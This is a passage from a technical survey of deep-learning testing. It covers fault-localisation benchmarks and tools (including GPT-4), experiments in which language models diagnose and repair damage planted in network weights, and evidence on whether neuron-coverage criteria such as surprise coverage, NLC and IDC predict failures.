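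### How good the recorded answers are

Benchmarks of faulty programs treat the recorded fix as the right answer, but some of these fixes are doubtful. In the DeepLocalize benchmark, accuracy fell after the fix in two of the GitHub programs, from 76% to 75% and from 91% to 86%. One network from Stack Overflow had 100% accuracy and the same loss before and after the fix. The programs are also small. Of the 30 networks from Stack Overflow, 11 had fewer than 100 parameters, and one of them had four.

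Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, applied stricter checks to 58 faulty programs that other researchers had collected from the same two sites. They checked each program, its data and its fix against the original post, then tried to reproduce the fault and confirm that the fix improved the results significantly. Only nine programs passed, all from Stack Overflow.

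A fault that passes these checks can still have more than one valid fix. The classifier that never learned appears to be among the nine, but the DeepLocalize fix doesn't change its learning rate, which Kim and colleagues list as a third fault. They searched for other valid fixes by changing one setting at a time, training each variant ten times, and keeping those that did at least as well as the recorded fix. With up to 48 hours per program, the search found 13 alternatives for this classifier. Across all the real faults, the alternatives differed from the recorded fix in about six settings on average.

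### Language models compared with older tools

Kim and colleagues compared four localisation tools with GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. They ran them on the nine real programs and on 13 more that a mutation tool had each given one wrong setting. (Researchers also use such mutants to judge coverage criteria.) The table gives each tool's recall, the share of a program's faults that it named, averaged over all 22 programs. The last column scores each tool against whichever valid fix was closest to its answer.

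| Tool | Method | Recorded fix only | Any known fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | classifier trained on mutated programs | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Neuralint | 23 rules, applied without training the network | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| UMLAUT | ten rules of thumb, some checked during training | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| DeepDiagnosis | watches training, built on DeepLocalize | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 | reads the program | 0.84 | 0.91 |

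DeepFD's recall doubled when the scoring accepted alternative fixes, so much of its apparent failure came from too narrow a list of correct answers. But the more lenient scoring also helps lucky guesses. One program had 291 alternative fixes, and a tool needed to match only one of them. DeepDiagnosis did badly under both scoring methods. It identified one of the 24 recorded faults in the real programs, which shows how much harder it is to identify a mistake than to detect that training has gone wrong.

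GPT-4 found all 13 planted faults and had a recall of 0.62 on the real ones. It also made many wrong suggestions, with a precision (the share of named faults that were in the recorded fix) of 0.39. Its answers varied between runs of the same prompt, and in one run it repeated itself until it reached the length limit. One of the researchers matched its answers to fault types by hand, so the scores involve some judgement. GPT-4 was the fastest because it only has to read the program, whereas DeepFD trains the network 20 times before giving an answer.

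The results on the real programs are less impressive than they look, because a few kinds of mistake are very common there. A tester who always blamed the activation function, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of training passes, without reading the programs, would have had a recall of 0.76 and a precision of 0.47, compared with GPT-4's precision of 0.42. That list was chosen with hindsight, and it does not say which layer has the wrong activation function. It would have found only five of the 13 planted faults, so GPT-4's perfect recall on those is better evidence that it can locate a mistake. However, the planted faults were single wrong settings in programs for familiar tasks such as MNIST, where an unusual value is easy to spot.

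Language models also did best at repair. Kim and colleagues report that GPT-4 did 82% better than the next best tool, and that trying settings at random often beat AutoTrainer, a dedicated repair tool. In an early trial, telling the language models which settings were faulty hardly changed their repairs, so this information apparently added little to what they could work out from the program.

### Faults without visible symptoms

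DeepLocalize relies on abnormal values to find a fault, but some faults leave the values looking normal. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes one in Diffusers, a library for image generators. A transformer uses three weight matrices, called projections, to decide which parts of its input to combine. For speed, a library function copied the three into a single matrix and used that, but left the originals in place. LoRA, a fine-tuning method, then attached its trainable weights to the originals, which no longer affected the output. The program ran without errors or invalid values, and the only sign of the fault was that training did not change the model's behaviour.

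To find such faults, Jahan and colleagues extended DEFault, the classifier of faulty training programs, into DEFault++. It measures each component separately during training, for example how widely the model spreads its attention and how actively each projection changes. It combines these measurements with a graph of how faults spread between components to predict whether there is a fault, which of 12 categories it belongs to, and which of 45 causes explains it.

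No benchmark recorded transformer faults at this level of detail, so Jahan and colleagues made one by mutation, with 5,556 labelled runs from seven models. DEFault++ detected faults with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.83 to 0.91, but this score doesn't measure how well it located them. Clearer evidence that it helps locate faults comes from a study of 21 developers, who chose the right repair 57% of the time without the tool and 83% with it.

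### Damage planted in trained weights

To test whether a method can find particular weights, experimenters need to damage those weights directly. If they plant a backdoor instead, as in the tests of SHARPEN, they know what caused the fault but not which weights carry it, because training determines that.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), the experimenters damaged copies of four Qwen3.5 language models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In each copy, they replaced eight rows of one layer's output matrix with random numbers 200 times as spread out as the matrix's normal weights. Each damaged copy then solved none of 200 test problems. The undamaged version of each model had 20 test runs to find and repair the damage. It could read the copy's weights but was told only that some values were corrupted.

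Each model had one attempt, and only the largest succeeded. It first found that activations grew sharply with depth, so it edited the earliest layers, which did not help. It then compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median weight. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix, in layer 30 of 64, and at most 162 in the others. The 2-billion-parameter model failed to read any weights. The 4-billion model identified layer 21 as damaged instead of layer 15. The 9-billion model printed a table in which the damaged matrix had about eight times the spread of any other, but did not mention the difference.

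The repair was less successful than the diagnosis. The 27-billion model's edit also changed 19 healthy matrices, and it raised the copy's accuracy from 0 to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the original. When the experimenters applied only the change to layer 30, accuracy rose to 55%. With only the changes to the other 19 matrices, the copy solved one problem in 200.

One success in one attempt cannot show how often the largest model would find such damage. The search itself didn't need a language model, since a short script that ranked the matrices by the same ratio would have put layer 30 first. The model's contribution was to come up with that test after its first guess had failed.

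Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, ran more sessions and compared the language model with simple rules. They damaged five small models of 70 to 500 million parameters by adding a disturbance to 64 columns of a matrix in each of two layers. The small models' task was to complete sentences with adjectives such as "hot" or "cold". An outside language model inspected each damaged model through tools that ranked the layers by how abnormal they looked. It chose which layers to edit and how, tested up to five candidate repairs, and kept one.

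The edits removed each chosen column's component along the estimated direction of the damage. This usually does not restore the original weights, because it also removes the part of the original column that lay in that direction. For example, if a column was (1, 2) and the damage added (3, 0), the damaged column is (4, 2) and the edit gives (0, 2).

The table gives average accuracy over three damaged copies of each of the three text-generating models. The fixed rule always edits the two most abnormal layers in the same way. The automatic search is a statistical optimiser that could also test five candidates.

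| Model | Original | Damaged | Language model | Fixed rule | Automatic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 75.0% | 2.1% | 74.5% | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| Pythia | 70.3% | 0% | 65.6% | 66.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 76.6% | 0% | 76.6% | 54.2% | 76.6% |

The language model recovered most of the lost accuracy in all nine of these sessions, and in five more with other kinds of damage to SmolLM2. The remaining six sessions used two models that fill in a missing word, and the damage hardly affected their accuracy on this test. On reworded sentences, the damage cut one model's accuracy from 53% to 13%, and the repair raised it to 50%. The other model's accuracy fell from 64% to 45% and recovered only to 54%.

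The fixed rule did about as well on SmolLM2 and Pythia, so the language model's choices mattered little there. The language model's advantage on Qwen2.5 came from a single session, in which it kept the same two layers but changed how it estimated the direction of the damage. On Pythia, one way of estimating the direction gave 0% accuracy even with the right layers, so a failed repair does not prove that the location was wrong.

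Bolla and colleagues also tested 15 cases that combined damage to an attention head, the scale of two layers and a few columns. The language model identified every damaged place in all 15, and average accuracy rose from 25% to 71%, close to the original 72%. A script that could test the same number of candidates did equally well. Starting a session also returned a name for the damage that could reveal some of its properties, and Bolla and colleagues say they cannot rule out that this helped the language model.

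### Planted damage is easier to find

The damage in both experiments was unusually visible. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, the experimenters first tried weaker noise on the same eight rows of the 27-billion-parameter model. The undamaged model solved 70% of a set of easy problems. The damaged copy solved 71% with noise 20 times the normal spread and 67% with noise 60 times the normal spread. The model failed only when the noise was strong enough to make the matrix stand out.

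A badly trained weight can be the same size as the others. Every non-zero weight in the lamp network has a size of 1, including the faulty one, so comparing the largest weight with the median would not reveal the fault. The weight is faulty because of its effect on particular inputs, which can't be seen from its size.

Bolla and colleagues also tried to repair failures caused by training. They caused these failures by fine-tuning four models on unrelated text, with too high a learning rate, or on examples with flipped labels. A script then tried edits similar to those that had worked on planted damage. For comparison, they trained the failed models for 25 steps on examples with correct answers.

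| Cause of failure | Accuracy after failure | After scripted edits | After brief training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 34.9% | 35.5% | 74.6% |
| High learning rate | 60.2% | 60.8% | 76.8% |
| Flipped labels | 50.8% | 50.8% | 71.9% |

The edits achieved almost nothing, so success with planted damage clearly did not carry over to these failures. The script may still have looked in the right places, since the edits may have been unsuitable, and no one knows where the right places are or whether there are only a few. On undamaged models, similar edits raised Qwen2.5 from 45 correct answers out of 96 to 46 or 47, and lowered Pythia from 10 to between 5 and 8.

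Benchmarks of faulty programs have a different limit, which is that their known faults are lines of code and so cannot be used to check a ranking of neurons. A wrong line can leave every weight in the network badly trained, and correcting it means training again. Finding that line does not show that a tool could find an undertrained neuron. None of these experiments tested DeepFault, CARE or Arachne, so they do not show how often the neurons and weights that those methods rank highest are faulty.

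Deliberately damaging a network's weights could provide such a test. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* proposes varying the place, kind and strength of the damage to measure how often a model finds it. For methods that rank neurons, the most useful cases would be weights that cause failures but are ordinary in size, like the one in the lamp network. The experimenters would know which weights they had damaged, and the method could find them only through the network's behaviour.

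## Does higher coverage go with finding more failures?

Testing for full coverage does not require ranking neurons, so a wrong ranking cannot mislead the tester. However, aiming for full coverage is worthwhile only if a test suite with higher coverage finds more failures, or failures with a wider range of causes, than a suite of the same size with lower coverage.

### How many tests full coverage takes

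Published figures for neuron coverage are hard to reconcile. Pei and colleagues ran all 10,000 MNIST test images through their digit classifiers and covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons. But Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) point out in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* that a few samples can easily reach high neuron coverage, and some experiments have reached nearly 100% with about 25 inputs.

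Different thresholds can produce a gap of this size. If a neuron exceeds the threshold on a share $p$ of all inputs, the chance that at least one of $n$ random inputs covers it is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With a threshold of zero, many neurons are active on at least a fifth of all inputs. 25 inputs cover such a neuron in at least 99.6% of cases. If the threshold is so high that only one input in 10,000 activates the neuron, 10,000 inputs cover it in only 63% of cases.

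Neuron coverage also depends on the scale of the activations, which is partly arbitrary. Suppose we multiply the incoming weights and the bias of $h_3$ in the lamp network by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. The outputs stay the same, but on test C the activation of $h_3$ rises from 0.3 to 3. At a threshold of 0.75, this raises neuron coverage from zero to one third. Rescaling each layer to run from 0 to 1, as Pei and colleagues did, cancels a change that affects the whole layer equally, but not a change to one neuron. It also makes each neuron's coverage depend on the other neurons in its layer. On test C, for example, the activation of $h_2$ rescales to 0.67 in the original network and to 0.07 in the altered one.

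Full coverage does not guarantee varied tests either. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) plotted the activations of a two-neuron layer in an MNIST classifier. Images of the digit 1 were enough to cover both neurons, so a test suite of only those images would fully cover that layer.

### Larger suites have higher coverage anyway

Adding tests to a suite never lowers neuron coverage or the similar criteria defined earlier, and it gives the suite more chances to find failures. Coverage and the number of failures found will therefore rise together even if they are otherwise unrelated. Suppose a network has 100 neurons and 100 faults, and a random input has a 1% chance of covering any given neuron and a 1% chance of revealing any given fault, all independently. On average, 50 inputs cover 39% of the neurons and reveal 39% of the faults, while with 200 inputs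 both figures are 87%. Coverage therefore predicts the number of faults found very well across suites of different sizes, but not at all among suites that each have 50 inputs.

In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) found this problem in the experiments that introduced several of the criteria. Those experiments measured a test set's coverage, added an equal number of adversarial inputs, and took the rise in coverage as a sign that the criterion responds to adversarial inputs. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on a CIFAR-10 network, with ordinary images as a control. With 5,000 test images, k-multisection coverage was 58.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial inputs raised it to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5%.

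### The same tests on different networks

Dong and colleagues ran the same tests on different networks. They trained 25 networks, 14 for MNIST and 11 for CIFAR-10, attacked each with three methods, and retrained it separately on each method's adversarial inputs. Including the originals, they had 100 networks. They measured each network's coverage on its dataset's original test set and compared it with estimates of robustness.

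Neuron coverage correlated negatively with robustness, between −0.16 and −0.29, when robustness meant the estimated size of the smallest change that fools the network. Networks with higher coverage therefore tended to be less robust by this measure. Only strong-activation coverage on CIFAR-10 had a positive correlation, and it was weak. The results varied with the type of network.

This design controls for suite size but does not match a tester's usual task, which is choosing among suites for one network. Some of the differences in coverage may also come from the scale of the activations.

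Dong and colleagues then asked whether tests that raise coverage are better for retraining. Retraining on adversarial inputs that raised coverage more did not improve robustness more. However, they calculated the rise in coverage by adding the adversarial inputs to the test set, so the size of the test set was no longer constant.

### Different suites of the same size

Chen and colleagues tested whether suites with higher coverage also contain a larger share of adversarial inputs, which is what a tester needs to know. They used nine combinations of network and data, including image classifiers, two steering networks for cars and a speech recogniser. For each combination and each attack, they drew 500 suites of the same size (100, 500 or 1,000 inputs), each mixing ordinary and adversarial inputs in a random proportion. They calculated the rank correlation between coverage and the share of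 adversarial inputs, which is 1 if the suites have the same order by both measures and −1 if the orders are opposite.

They tested the five criteria defined earlier and two versions of surprise coverage. Surprise coverage scores how unusual a test's activations are compared with those of the training data. It divides the range between a lower and an upper limit into sections and counts those that contain at least one test's score. The likelihood-based version scores how rare the activations are, and the distance-based version scores how far they are from those of training examples in the same class, relative to the distance to other classes.

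With suites of 1,000 inputs, k-multisection coverage had a correlation of at least 0.4 with the share of adversarial inputs in only one of 29 cases, and a significant negative correlation in 13. Strong-activation coverage had a correlation of at least 0.4 in five cases. Likelihood-based surprise coverage did much better, with moderate to very strong correlations on five of the nine combinations and values as high as 0.99. The results were almost the same when Chen and colleagues used the share of failures instead.

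One coverage criterion can also rise while another falls across the same test suites. For one steering network, Chen and colleagues made adversarial images by blocking out parts of the camera's view. Suites with more of these images had higher strong-activation coverage (a correlation of 0.81) and lower k-multisection coverage (−0.99). This is probably because the blocked images push some neurons above their training range. Activations above that range count towards strong-activation coverage but fall outside the sections that k-multisection coverage counts.

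The success of surprise coverage depended on its upper limit, which is meant to exclude irrelevant inputs. Chen and colleagues first set the limit at the highest score of any test input. When they lowered it to exclude the top tenth of scores, the correlation for likelihood-based surprise coverage fell from about 0.91 to between −0.23 and 0.08 on MNIST, and from between 0.54 and 0.71 to about −0.85 on one CIFAR-10 network. They found no guidance on how to set the limit, so a tester could not know in advance whether high coverage was a good sign.

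On suites of ordinary inputs only, no criterion reached a correlation of 0.4 with the share of failures, and 74% of cases showed no significant correlation. Chen and colleagues explain that these networks rarely fail on ordinary inputs, so the share of failures hardly varies from suite to suite. Large random suites also resemble one another even when failures are common. For example, one of their networks fails on 35% of the ImageNet photographs, but about two thirds of random suites of 1,000 photographs would contain between 338 and 368 failures. With so little variation, a criterion would need a close link with failures to show a high correlation. The experiment therefore rules out a strong relationship on ordinary inputs more convincingly than a modest one.

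### Raising coverage on purpose

*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of deliberately increasing coverage, which a correlation cannot show. The study added a term that rewards higher neuron coverage to an attack that changes an image step by step to increase the network's loss. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022), the extra term made the attack worse at producing adversarial inputs. Kim and colleagues, in their 2026 review of coverage criteria, add that the inputs could look less natural and that coverage sometimes correlated negatively with finding faults.

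This is more direct evidence than a correlation across random test suites, because the experimenters changed coverage themselves. But the attack they used was already good at causing failures, and adding any second goal might have made it less effective. The result does not show that coverage is a poor guide for a tester without such an attack.

Yang and colleagues replicated an earlier comparison on four image datasets and nine networks. They used DeepHunter, a tool that alters images to try to raise coverage, and split the altered images into those that raised it and those that did not. Retraining on the first group did not produce significantly better networks than retraining on the second, although it should have if coverage identifies informative tests. Attacks that follow the gradient of the loss found more failures than DeepHunter.

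However, the two kinds of method did not find the same failures. Retraining on the inputs from one did not repair the failures found by the other, even when Yang and colleagues limited DeepHunter to the kind of pixel changes that the gradient attacks make. A method that finds fewer failures can therefore find some that the other misses, which a comparison of totals does not show.

### Counting faults instead of failures

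In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) estimated the number of faults as *CAFD* does, by counting each cluster of similar failing images as one fault. They found between 85 and 187 clusters for each of their six combinations of network and dataset.

To check that a cluster has a common cause, they retrained two networks on the original training data plus 85% of the images in one cluster at a time. Accuracy on the remaining images of that cluster rose from zero to an average of 67% in one network and 69% in the other. On the other clusters, it rose only to 28% and 30%. The clusters are thus a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for separate faults, since retraining on one also fixed some failures in the others.

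Aghababaeyan and colleagues drew 60 random suites at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 ordinary images, and calculated the correlation separately for each size. Six combinations at five sizes gave 30 results for each criterion. The table shows how many of these were positive and significant, next to the number of cases in which Chen and colleagues found a correlation of at least 0.4 on mixed suites of 1,000 inputs.

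| Criterion | Mixed suites, adversarial share (Chen and colleagues) | Ordinary images, number of faults (Aghababaeyan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 0 of 29 | 2 of 30 |
| Top-k | 2 of 29 | 4 of 30 |
| k-multisection | 1 of 29 | 5 of 30 |
| Boundary | 3 of 29 | 2 of 30 |
| Strong activation | 5 of 29 | 2 of 30 |
| Surprise, likelihood-based | 13 of 29 | 3 of 30 |
| Surprise, distance-based | 5 of 25 | 0 of 30 |
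| Geometric diversity | not tested | 30 of 30 |

Likelihood-based surprise coverage, the best criterion on mixed suites, had a significant positive correlation with faults in only 3 of 30 cases. It apparently responds more to adversarial inputs than to the variety of ordinary failures.

The seven coverage criteria together had 18 positive results out of 210, where chance alone would give about five, so the relationship may be weak rather than absent. With 60 suites, a correlation has to be about 0.25 to be significant, so the experiment would often miss a smaller one. Aghababaeyan and colleagues also set the threshold for neuron coverage at only 10%, which could have hidden a relationship. If most suites already cover nearly every neuron, coverage varies too little to show a correlation.

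Geometric diversity, the measure that did best, ignores the tested network. It describes each image by the features that a standard image network, VGG-16, extracts from it. If the rows of a matrix $V$ are the features of the images in a suite, the diversity is

$$G = \det(VV^{\mathsf T})$$

This is the square of the volume that the rows span. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a diversity of 1, while two with features (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) have a diversity of only 0.01, because they point in nearly the same direction.

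The comparison somewhat favours this measure because the clusters that define the faults also come from VGG-16 features. A suite with more varied features may reach more clusters for that reason alone. Aghababaeyan and colleagues partly checked for this by clustering the whole test set, including the inputs the network classified correctly. The number of these clusters a suite reached did not correlate with the number of faults it found.

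The correlations for geometric diversity are also modest. The 20 values for four of the six combinations lie between 0.25 and 0.39, a narrower spread than chance would normally produce with 60 suites, so an independent repeat would be valuable. In preliminary experiments where Aghababaeyan and colleagues counted failures instead of faults, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the number of failures.

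### Results in favour of coverage

Yuan and colleagues agree that the older criteria are weak indicators of a test suite's quality, but attribute this to their design. Those criteria reduce continuous activations to a few states and treat each neuron separately, although the neurons in a layer vary together. Even a neuron below the activation threshold can affect the network's output. Yuan and colleagues propose eight requirements for a better criterion, including that it should describe continuous activations and the correlations between neurons, take little computation to update, and have no settings to choose.

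Their criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), measures how widely the activations in each layer spread. For neurons $i$ and $j$ in a layer, the covariance $c_{ij}$ is the average product of their deviations from their own averages, and $c_{ii}$ is the variance of neuron $i$. For layers $l$ with $m_l$ neurons each,

$$\mathrm{NLC} = \sum_l \frac{1}{m_l^2}\sum_{i,j}\lvert c_{ij}\rvert$$

Yuan and colleagues evaluated NLC on nine networks, which included classifiers and generators and covered both images and text. NLC correlated with the diversity of a test suite and with its ability to reveal errors. When they used NLC to guide changes to test inputs, the search found many varied, natural-looking errors. Kim and colleagues, who criticise much of the evaluation, call this search experiment properly designed. The experiment is the best evidence that some measure of a network's activity can help find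 failures.

Another experiment compared the original test set of 10,000 images with 1,000 images that an attack had altered without changing the network's answers. Yuan and colleagues assumed that a good criterion should give the test set higher coverage, since it is larger and the altered images cause no new failures. Only NLC did so. The older criteria gave the altered images higher coverage, so the alteration itself raised their coverage.

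Kim and colleagues dispute the assumption that altered images make worse tests. The altered images lie closer to the boundaries between classes, where a later version of the network might go wrong. To test this, they made 101 CIFAR-10 networks with deliberate mistakes in their training. The ordinary test set exposed 44 of them, and a version altered in the same way exposed 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but it undermines the assumption.

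In 2023, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues introduced TEASMA, a method that can use coverage to predict what share of a network's faults a test set will detect. It draws many subsets of the network's training data and records each subset's adequacy score, which can be a coverage figure, and the share of faults it detects. It then fits a model for that particular network, which predicts the share for a new test set from its score. The predictions closely matched the actual shares, even with distance-based surprise coverage, which had no positive result in the experiments of Aghababaeyan and colleagues.

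The two findings can both be right. If the subsets differ in size, coverage and detected faults will both rise with size, as in the example with 100 neurons and 100 faults. The model can then predict well even if coverage adds nothing at a fixed size. The prediction still helps someone decide whether a suite is large enough. Showing that it also helps in choosing between two suites of 500 tests would require a comparison with a model that uses only suite size.

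### What a coverage criterion should guarantee

Kim and colleagues argue that NLC is not a coverage criterion, because it lacks the three properties that the textbook definition implies: coverage never falls, does not depend on the order of the tests, and has a maximum.

For a single neuron, NLC is simply the variance, which fell from 100 to 62.5 in the earlier example when tests that give 5 and −5 joined those that give 10 and −10. Yuan and colleagues prevent such falls by updating NLC only when a new test raises it, and ignoring the test otherwise. The result then depends on the order:

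| Order of the tests | After the first two | After all four |
|---|---|---|
| 10, −10, then 5, −5 | 100 | 100 (the last two ignored) |
| 5, −5, then 10, −10 | 25 | 62.5 |

The same four tests can thus give a result 37.5% lower. Kim and colleagues measured the effect on real networks by shuffling each test set 20 times. The gap between the highest and lowest NLC was 0.8 to 4.2% of the highest value on CIFAR-10 and 7.5 to 10.42% on ImageNet. If the NLC of two ImageNet suites differs by less than this gap, shuffling might reverse their ranking.

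NLC also has no upper limit, so its value does not show how much testing is left to do. For example, tests A to C give about 0.025 for the hidden layer of the lamp network. When the layers are added up, a layer with large activations can also dominate the total. In the networks that Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer always contributed over 89% of the total, so they recommend reporting each layer separately.

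The sum of covariances also discards much of the information it starts from. Kim and colleagues compare these two layers of three neurons:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&1&0\\1&4&1\\0&1&4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}4&0&2\\0&4&0\\2&0&4\end{pmatrix}$$

The middle neuron varies with both others in the first and with neither in the second. NLC is the same for both, because the absolute values add up to 16 in each. The determinant, which Kim and colleagues suggest instead, is 56 for the first and 48 for the second. Like geometric diversity, it measures a volume. However, it takes longer to compute, and they say it would not provide the three missing properties.

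These properties matter most to someone who wants to set a target or track progress. A search for failures can use a measure without a maximum, as the search experiment with NLC shows. Neuron coverage has all three properties, so they are not enough to make a criterion useful. Surprise coverage gets its maximum by dividing an open-ended score into sections below an upper limit, and changing that limit was enough to reverse the correlation between surprise coverage and adversarial inputs.

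### Why a weak correlation does not settle the question

Kim and colleagues also argue that coverage and failure finding are different aims. A suite of only difficult inputs may fail often while exercising little of the network, and a broad suite of normal inputs may exercise much of the network but rarely fail. In the lamp network, for example, a suite of the readings (0.8, 1.0), (0.8, 0.9) and (0.85, 0.95) fails on all three but never activates $h_1$, so its neuron coverage is two thirds at a threshold of zero. The suite of tests A, B and (0.9, 0.7) has full coverage and no failures.

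Chen and colleagues measured a low correlation between coverage and the share of failing tests, but this does not by itself refute coverage. A suite with high coverage is supposed to leave fewer places where a fault could go unnoticed, even if most of its tests pass. This holds in the lamp network. Of all random suites of ten readings, 74% activate $h_3$ at least once, and 37% of these contain a failure. The suites that never activate $h_3$ contain no failures, because the fault has no effect when that neuron is at zero.

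This works because the threshold is zero and the fault affects the output only through one neuron. At a threshold of 0.5, none of the failing inputs covers $h_3$, so covering it is no longer necessary for finding the fault. In a large network, a fault may involve many neurons that are active on most inputs. Nearly every suite then covers those neurons, whether or not it reveals the fault.

The argument about different aims is a weaker answer to the results of Aghababaeyan and colleagues. They counted the distinct faults found by test suites of equal size, which is close to what coverage is supposed to improve, and still found few positive correlations. Kim and colleagues themselves write that the main goal of a criterion is to ensure that a test set can detect all or most faults. They recommend judging criteria by real or planted faults, including coding mistakes and wrong settings, because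 most studies have used only adversarial inputs.

They also suggest building a series of suites, each containing the one before, and checking how coverage changes as the suites get stronger. Suite size would grow at every step, so the experiment would need to control for it. One way is to take two copies of a suite, add 100 tests that raise coverage to the first and 100 random tests to the second, and count the new faults each reveals.

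Kim and colleagues consider 100% coverage impractical even for ordinary programs, where developers focus on the requirements that matter most. For networks, they suggest focusing on the neurons or layers responsible for faulty behaviour. They consider it unresolved how much testers would lose by doing this instead of pursuing full coverage.

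## Covering only the neurons that matter

A tester who finds full coverage impractical can instead aim to cover a smaller part of the network. DeepImportance and Neuron Path Coverage measure coverage of the neurons that contribute most to the network's decisions, and causality-aware coverage measures coverage of causal links between neurons. None of the three requires known failures to select what to cover, so a tester can use them from the start.

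### How DeepImportance builds its list

Gerasimou, Eniser and two colleagues presented DeepImportance in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (2020); three of the four had also developed DeepFault. The tester chooses one layer, usually the last hidden one, and runs the training data through the network. For each input, layer-wise relevance propagation (which NP-SBFL also uses) divides the output value among the neurons according to how much each contributed. DeepImportance adds up each neuron's share over all the inputs and selects the $m$ neurons with the highest totals.

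It then groups each selected neuron's activations into clusters of similar values. For each candidate number of clusters, it calculates every value's average distance $A$ to the other values in its cluster and average distance $B$ to the values in the nearest other cluster. It picks the number with the highest average of $(B-A)/\max(A,B)$, which is close to 1 when the clusters are compact and far apart.

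Each test requirement is a combination of clusters, one for each selected neuron. A test covers the combination whose cluster centres are closest to the activations it produces. If neuron $n$ has $C_n$ clusters, importance-driven coverage (IDC) is

$$\mathrm{IDC}(T) = \frac{\text{number of combinations covered by at least one test in } T}{\prod_n C_n}$$

The number of combinations is the product of the neurons' cluster counts, so it grows very quickly. Six neurons with three clusters each give $3^6 = 729$ combinations, and 12 give 531,441. If all 84 neurons in the last hidden layer of LeNet-5 had two clusters each, there would be $2^{84}$, or about $1.9 \times 10^{25}$. A single test can cover many neurons under neuron coverage but only one combination under IDC, so full IDC coverage takes at least as many tests as there are combinations. DeepImportance therefore has to select a few neurons.

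Even a small increase in $m$ makes the target much harder to reach. On LeNet-4, a similar digit classifier, the MNIST test images covered 58.8% of the combinations for six neurons, 26.9% for eight, 13.5% for ten and 4.5% for 12.

*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) limits this growth by covering neurons two at a time, on the grounds that nearly all failures involve only a few interacting parameters. With DeepImportance's clusters, this would reduce the 729 combinations for six neurons to 135, since six neurons form 15 pairs and each pair has nine combinations. For twelve neurons, the 531,441 combinations would fall to 594, and each test would cover 66 of them. This approach can miss failures that need three or more neurons to act together.

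### What IDC responded to

To check the selection, Gerasimou and colleagues altered the most relevant pixels of each image and measured how much the activations changed. On LeNet-5, the activations of the selected neurons changed by 4.18 on average, compared with 0.93 for randomly chosen neurons. This difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because relevance is proportional to activation. The selected neurons therefore probably have larger activations, which change more for the same percentage change.

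They also added noisy copies of the images to each test set, with the noise either on the 2% of pixels most relevant to the decision or on the same number of random pixels. IDC was higher with noise on the relevant pixels in all 20 comparisons, across five networks and four values of $m$. With six neurons, though, the difference was only 0.8 to 2.5 percentage points. Neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage were higher with noise on random pixels in all five networks.

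In a third experiment, they added adversarial inputs from four attacks. As a control, they used noisy images, most of which the network classified correctly. The table gives LeNet-5's coverage in per cent.

| Criterion | Test images | With noise | With FGSM | With BIM | With JSMA | With C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, six neurons | 47.0 | 48.1 | 51.6 | 51.6 | 49.8 | 49.8 |
| Neuron coverage | 75.3 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 84.7 | 75.3 | 75.3 |
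| k-multisection | 69.2 | 71.5 | 79.6 | 76.1 | 74.3 | 70.6 |
| Strong activation | 13.8 | 13.8 | 71.3 | 83.2 | 21.1 | 13.8 |
| Surprise, likelihood-based | 13.8 | 10.8 | 40.4 | 42.4 | 61.0 | 15.2 |

IDC rose more with every attack than with noise, on this network and on two others. But the gaps on LeNet-5 were only 1.7 to 3.5 points, and IDC for the unaltered test images had a standard deviation of 3 points over five runs. Likelihood-based surprise coverage had larger gaps, but its figures are doubtful because adding the noisy images to the test set lowered coverage, which is impossible under its definition.

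IDC's small response is partly due to its design. Every test counts towards the nearest combination, however far away that is, so an activation far outside the training range counts as an ordinary high value. Strong-activation coverage counts only such extreme values, which would explain why it rose sharply with two of the attacks and not at all with C&W. Gerasimou and colleagues did not test whether suites with higher IDC find more ordinary failures or more distinct faults.

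### Following a decision through the layers

Unlike DeepImportance, which examines one layer, Neuron Path Coverage traces each decision through every layer. Xie, Li and colleagues introduce it in *NPC* (2022). It selects the most relevant neurons in each layer as NP-SBFL does, with a cut-off between 70 and 90% of the output's value in the main experiments. These neurons form the input's critical decision path.

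Xie and colleagues extract a path for every training input, group the paths of each class into four or seven clusters, and merge each cluster into one typical path. A neuron belongs to the typical path if it is on a large enough share of the individual ones. If $P_l$ is the set of neurons on a new test's path in layer $l$, and $Q_l$ the set on a typical path, their similarity is

$$J_l = \frac{\lvert P_l \cap Q_l \rvert}{\lvert P_l \cup Q_l \rvert}$$

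The structural version of the criterion measures the overlap between paths from 0 to 1, divides that range into 200 sections, and requires a test in each section for every layer of every typical path. The activation-based version uses the distance between activations instead. With ten classes and four typical paths per class, there are $10 \times 4 \times 200 = 8{,}000$ requirements per layer, so the total grows linearly with the number of layers.

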